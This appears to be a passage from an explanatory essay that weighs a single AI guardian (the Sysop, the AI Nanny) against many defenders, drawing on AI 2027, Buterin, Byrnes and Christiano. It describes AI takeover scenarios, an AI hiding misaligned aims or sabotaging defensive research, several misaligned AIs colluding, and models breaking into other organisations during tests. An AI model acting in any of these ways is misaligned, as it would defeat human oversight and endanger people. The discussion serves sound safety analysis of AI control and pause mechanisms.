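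If an AI worm spread as slowly as the Toronto laboratory's, companies with divided networks and limited account access could probably rely on people to contain it over several days. A worm as fast as Slammer that used an unknown flaw in common software would still require an automatic response within seconds. Safer code makes such flaws rarer, and a head start gives defenders a chance to find them first, but a single missed flaw could be enough for a fast worm to spread.

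Self-improving AI may also leave defenders little time if each doubling takes less time than the last. Hardening can limit what a dangerous system can reach, but it doesn't slow research. If even one leading developer refuses to slow down, others may have only weeks to recognise the acceleration and respond.

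## One guardian compared with many defenders

A guardian would not need every developer to agree to a slowdown, because it could stop any that refused by force. It could also act on an alarm without first convincing a hundred separate organisations. Whether this would make the response faster overall depends on what the guardian is allowed to do, and on how long people would take to build it and agree to obey it.

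### The Sysop and the AI Nanny

The "Sysop", short for system operator, is one of the most powerful guardians anyone has proposed. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, expected the first AI smarter than people to soon become vastly more capable. If its makers had given it goodwill towards people, he thought it would probably become a kind of operating system for the whole solar system. People could do as they liked with any matter they owned, but an attempt to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would fail, much as an illegal operation fails on a computer.

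Yudkowsky compared a world of many separate superintelligences to turning over a deck of cards. Most would be good, but sooner or later one would be an aggressor, and it would overrun everyone not already under another superintelligence's protection. He also saw a danger in very strong defences. If nobody could break into a society, nobody could rescue people its rulers were torturing.

Suppose each new system has a 1% chance of being an aggressor. Among 100 systems, the chance of at least one aggressor is 63%. A single guardian with the same chance of being an aggressor poses a 1% risk. This comparison assumes that one aggressor is enough for disaster. If separate defenders could contain 99 of every 100 aggressors, the risk from 100 systems would also be about 1%. Yudkowsky accepted that the most advanced technology might favour either attack or defence. He also wrote that if no single entity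 could be trusted with power, a well-meaning AI would have to leave many civilisations independent. But he thought evolution had made humans prone to abuse power, and saw no reason to expect the same of an AI.

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposes a more limited guardian. Goertzel, an AI researcher, wanted it to keep dangerous technology under control while people worked out how to create a far more intelligent AI safely.

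| | Sysop | AI Nanny |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | As high as it can reach | As far above people as people are above apes, with a strong inhibition against rapid change |
| Reach | The solar system, and later all of human space | Worldwide surveillance, plus a vast number of robots and links to factories, cars and buildings |
| What it prevents | Violence against people and the abuse of any conscious being | Technologies that threaten its ability to do its job |
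| Main limit | Respect for each person's own choices | A strong inhibition against acts that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance |
| When it ends | No fixed date | It hands control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years |

The Nanny would judge for itself what most people would oppose, so this limit would not slow it down, but people would have no vote. The expiry date is also optional. Goertzel's later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, considers a version that would hold back superintelligence forever. Yudkowsky's later essay *What I Think, If Not Why* describes a superintelligence that sets up better rules for the world, fades into the background and finally vanishes, although he did not think programmers should build that plan into it.

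### Noticing the threat

A guardian with access to every hospital's records and every company's security logs could combine signals too weak for any one defender to notice. In the earlier example, ten hospitals that pooled their data detected an outbreak in 5.5 days instead of 55. Hospitals willing to share their data could do this without a guardian.

Separate observers have the advantage against kinds of threat the centre did not expect, because they are less likely to all make the same mistake. In May 2026 the laboratory in Kinshasa found the Bundibugyo virus that the one in Bunia had missed. If one authority had made both laboratories rely on the standard Ebola test, the virus could have spread unrecognised for longer. Owning the machines doesn't guarantee an early warning. Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents a week before OpenAI knew they had been there.

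### Giving the order

The time a guardian would save on decisions varies greatly. A guardian that didn't worry about offending the affected countries could have saved most of the 138 days WHO took to declare an emergency over Ebola in 2014. In 2026 it could have saved two days at most, because nearly all the delay came before the official report.

If the only authority hesitates, nobody else can act in its place. Marcus Hutchins stopped WannaCry without asking anyone, and Uganda could quarantine contacts without waiting for Congo to do the same. With many defenders, it is much less likely that all of them will fail to act, although those who act may be able to protect only themselves.

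Independence is more dangerous when one defender's action affects everyone. In 2003 someone released a worm called Welchia that removed another worm, Blaster, from infected computers and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Its traffic overloaded many networks. If each of 100 defenders has a 2% chance of doing something this reckless, the chance that at least one does is 87%. The same 2% chance is a much smaller problem if a mistake only disconnects the defender's own network.

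### Carrying it out

A single authority works well when a remedy already exists and the authority can deliver it. Chrome's silent updates reached nearly all users within three weeks, far faster than companies usually patch their machines. Yugoslavia's government vaccinated most of the country against smallpox within weeks because it had a vaccine and could make people cooperate.

A guardian could not speed up the two months of observation that regulators wanted after volunteers' second Covid-19 injection. With the Nanny's robots, it could build freezers and deliver doses faster, but it would still need a vaccine. Local consent takes time partly because local people have knowledge that matters. For example, a hospital technician may know that switching off a certain machine would kill a patient, and a guardian might overrule that technician.

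The case for compulsion is strongest when a single refusal is enough to cause a disaster. Health agencies can stop an epidemic without protecting everyone. But if one company running a dangerous AI system could cause a catastrophe, defenders have to wait for every company to stop, and the last one may never agree. A guardian could force that company to stop without waiting for its agreement.

### The delay before there is a guardian

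These savings apply only to threats that appear after the guardian is working. Goertzel thought people could build an AI Nanny in a couple of decades with an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project. One reader of his essay replied that this was too slow, because others would be building rival AI systems in the meantime.

*Nanny AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the idea, reports a more basic objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. They suggested that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a superintelligence safe. If so, the Nanny would save little or no time. Goertzel found a similar objection implausible, because the Nanny would not have to preserve its goals through repeated redesigns of itself. Forbidding such redesigns avoids one hard problem, but the builders would still have to choose the right goals and make sure the Nanny understood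 them.

Authorising a guardian could take even longer. Goertzel accepted that either one group would have to impose it on everyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more closely than they did. He expected cooperation to become easier as the dangers became clearer. But governments were still negotiating how to share pathogen samples and vaccines eight months after they adopted the pandemic agreement, and sharing these demands much less of them than obeying an AI guardian would.

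People would also need time to decide whether to trust the guardian. METR took 85 days to assess how fast AI was speeding up research at one company. The guardian's most serious faults might appear only once it had real power, when testing for them would be unsafe. If people had to approve each drastic action, much of the decision delay would return. A guardian therefore responds faster than separate defenders only if people have built it, tested it and given it permission to act before the threat arrives. Otherwise, that work adds to the response latency.

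### The dispute over *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, an imagined history of the next few years, in April 2025. In one ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain races against China and trusts a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend. A later system, Consensus-1, gains control of the world. In mid-2030 it secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones to kill the survivors.

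Buterin replied in July 2025 with an essay, which *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reposts with comments. He expected slower progress but accepted the scenario's timetable for the sake of argument. He objected that in the scenario the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay about the same. The scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to put air filters and virus sensors in buildings.

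He estimated that better air would cut the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune defences one and a half times. Multiplied together, these make an 18-fold cut, and he gave a range of 10 to 20. He thought this would stop even measles, whose R₀ is often put at 12 to 18. An 18-fold cut would bring its R down to 1 or less, but a tenfold cut would leave it above 1. The three numbers are guesses, and they assume very wide adoption.

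Buterin said these defences would work only if Consensus-1 did not control all local security forces, could not hack every defence at once and could not persuade people that they did not need to protect themselves. He thought all three conditions were achievable. Programmers with advanced AI could find the flaws in critical software before releasing it, and people's own AI could warn them about manipulation, even if it was slightly less capable than the manipulator. The defences would not have to win outright, because a high risk of failure might deter an AI that already held a powerful position.

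Kokotajlo doubted that anyone would have that slightly weaker but trustworthy AI. In his scenario, the leading companies race too fast to make their systems safe, then absorb or crush their rivals. The defenders' tools would come from the system they needed protection against. That system could fund many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it. He concluded that the most powerful AIs at any given time must be aligned, though less powerful ones might be misaligned without causing disaster.

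He agreed with Buterin that protecting potential victims is better than hunting down every attacker, but said it isn't always possible. Societies prevent murder mainly by catching murderers, because they can't make everyone impossible to kill. He also conceded that a real attack would probably be messier than the one in *AI 2027*. But surviving the first attack might not be enough. France could have a power grid no AI could hack and still lose a war to an army of robots built in America and China.

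In the discussion, Tom Davidson, whose model of self-improving AI appeared earlier, thought aligned AIs could safely be six months behind because taking over the physical world would take years. Kokotajlo feared that six months was too long. In the invented example of self-improving AI, capability grows about 2,000-fold in the six months after the first five doublings, but only threefold if the doubling time stays constant. So Davidson may be right if takeoff is slow or the attacker has to build factories first, and Kokotajlo may be right if takeoff is fast and the attacker can win through software alone.

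Davidson also suggested a way to catch an AI that sabotages defensive research. Human experts could list the 50 most promising projects and compare their list with the AI's. An excellent idea missing from the AI's list would be a reason for suspicion. Kokotajlo replied that experts would disagree about which ideas were excellent, so even an honest AI's list would differ from theirs, and employees who suspected the AI could not convince the rest.

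Having many powerful AIs does not guarantee that one will defend people. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, warned that several misaligned systems might cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson answered that one of them might betray the others if people offered it a better deal, backed by courts and contracts. Abram Demski doubted that even thousands of leading companies would produce very different AIs, because they would all use similar training methods and data. Yudkowsky objected that people seldom build defences in advance even when they can, and asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AIs had encouraged.

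Evidence from 2026 supports parts of both positions. Anthropic says different models increasingly find the same software flaws, which suggests that no developer has a long lead in finding them. This fits Buterin's hope for a close second. But both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations during tests, so a system that is close to the leader isn't necessarily safe to rely on.

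Kokotajlo shares Buterin's worry about a single dominant AI, and he wants international regulation of AI development rather than a Sysop. He says such a regulator would be a dominant power only in roughly the sense that the UN Security Council is one. Noah Weinberger, a political science student, pointed out that any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a decision. A regulator on that model would have central authority but might act no faster than separate governments.

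### Byrnes's argument about rogue AI

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* assumes a better starting position, in which some people already control powerful artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can do with their minds. A careless group then builds an AGI that is not under control. Byrnes doubts that the controlled systems could protect everyone from it.

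Byrnes lists the advantages of a system with no scruples in a passage from his introductory series, which Max Ra quotes in a comment. Such a system can steal resources, deceive people and start wars or pandemics, and it does not have to coordinate people who disagree. Defenders who obey the law can't break into a suspicious laboratory's computers, and they may need a judge's permission to have the police do it. Byrnes also thinks an AGI could wipe out humanity after very little preparation and then rebuild industry by itself. If so, people could not rely on the AGI's need for them as protection.

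*Michael Thiessen's Shortform* argues that an AI guarding one house can't just wait for attacks, because another AI might cut off its electricity. To be sure of protecting the house, it would have to control a large part of the world outside. On this view, a world of separate defenders is unstable, because each has a reason to become a guardian.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, offers the strongest answer. A rogue system has to grow before it can threaten the world, and for that it needs computers, money and people it can deceive. If controlled AI systems have already secured the computers, taken up the profitable opportunities and taught people to recognise deception, the rogue system will have little opportunity to grow. The defenders also start with nearly all the world's resources and can ask the police for help. They don't have to match every trick the rogue system could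 use, as long as they keep it small. Nor does each household need to control shared infrastructure such as the power grid, if the owners defend it well.

This answer depends on AI progressing gradually. Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to go from seeming irrelevant to far surpassing people within two years at most, which would give a rogue system huge opportunities before anyone could close them. He acknowledges that most AI safety researchers disagree. But defenders struggled even with the slower progress of 2026. Although Anthropic's partners had early access to Mythos, by November open-source maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

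### When the defence itself fails

A guardian's mistakes would affect everyone, including the people who noticed them. When asked what would happen if someone found a fatal flaw after the Nanny was switched on, Goertzel answered "Oops". He responded at more length to the worry that the developers might secretly programme it to obey them, arguing that they would have good reason not to, because anyone who suspected it might torture them for the password. He added that an open, international and democratic project would lower the risk further. This is weak protection against a government that controls the developers. Whoever captured a guardian could use it to watch and stop anyone who tried to take it back.

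A misaligned guardian would be even worse, because it might hide its aims until nobody could resist. Buterin objects that relying on one dominant AI removes the countermeasures people would need if it turned out to be misaligned. He thinks governments are likely to connect such an AI closely to their armed forces, and that this would increase the danger.

Separate defenders usually make more mistakes than a single guardian would, but smaller ones. A district that misses an outbreak can infect its neighbours, and a company that ignores a patch can give a worm a place to spread from. One defender's false alarm can also trigger others. Other defenders can often correct a local error, as the Kinshasa laboratory did, if the threat spreads slowly enough and the harm is not permanent. But nobody would be left to correct an error that ended civilisation, which is why Yudkowsky and Goertzel were willing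 to consider a guardian despite its dangers.

### Mixed designs

Defenders can share detection while each keeps the power to act. In the earlier example of 100 defenders, sharing the first alarm protected 90% of them 16 days sooner. Vigilante also lets each computer check an alarm without trusting the sender. These designs preserve local knowledge and need no ruler, but they do little about owners who ignore the alarm.

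Defenders can also agree on an automatic response in advance. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, as happened four times in March 2020. Nobody has to decide during the panic, and the measure covers only trading and ends by itself. Large internet providers could agree to block one type of traffic for an hour if three detectors from different suppliers raised the alarm within seconds. This could be fast enough for Slammer, which had to be filtered within about 80 seconds. People could use the hour to check whether the threat was real.

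The expiry limits the damage from mistakes. If false alarms trigger the block once a month, a one-hour limit means 12 hours of lost traffic a year. If each block lasted until a committee met three days later, the loss would be 36 days. An attacker could wait for the block to end, so people would need the power to renew it. WHO's temporary recommendations similarly lapse after three months unless WHO extends them. Buterin's proposed control on AI chips has the opposite default, since the chips would stop unless three international bodies approved their use each week. That default is safer if officials are likely to miss a real danger, but it makes a dispute between them much more harmful.

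For self-improving AI, companies could agree to pause their largest training runs for 30 days whenever outside evaluators measured progress above a set speed. If the evaluators took a month to recognise the acceleration and the pause then began immediately, capability in the invented example would grow about 1.7-fold between the end of the first five doublings and the pause. It would grow about 14-fold during the response latency of almost four months estimated earlier. The evaluators could not rely on the AI to measure its own progress, because a misaligned system might hide it. Anthropic's index would therefore be a poor trigger, since it uses Claude to rate Claude's work.

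Such an agreement would not bind a company that refused to join. Governments could close that gap by giving an international regulator the power to inspect large data centres and halt training runs there. The regulator would be a guardian for AI training only, with no authority over hospitals or home computers. It could work if dangerous AI continued to require large data centres, which are hard to hide. But Byrnes suspects that a future system could be trained on a single gaming graphics card, and tens of thousands of people might then be able to train such a system. To find them all, the regulator would need surveillance powers close to those of Goertzel's Nanny.
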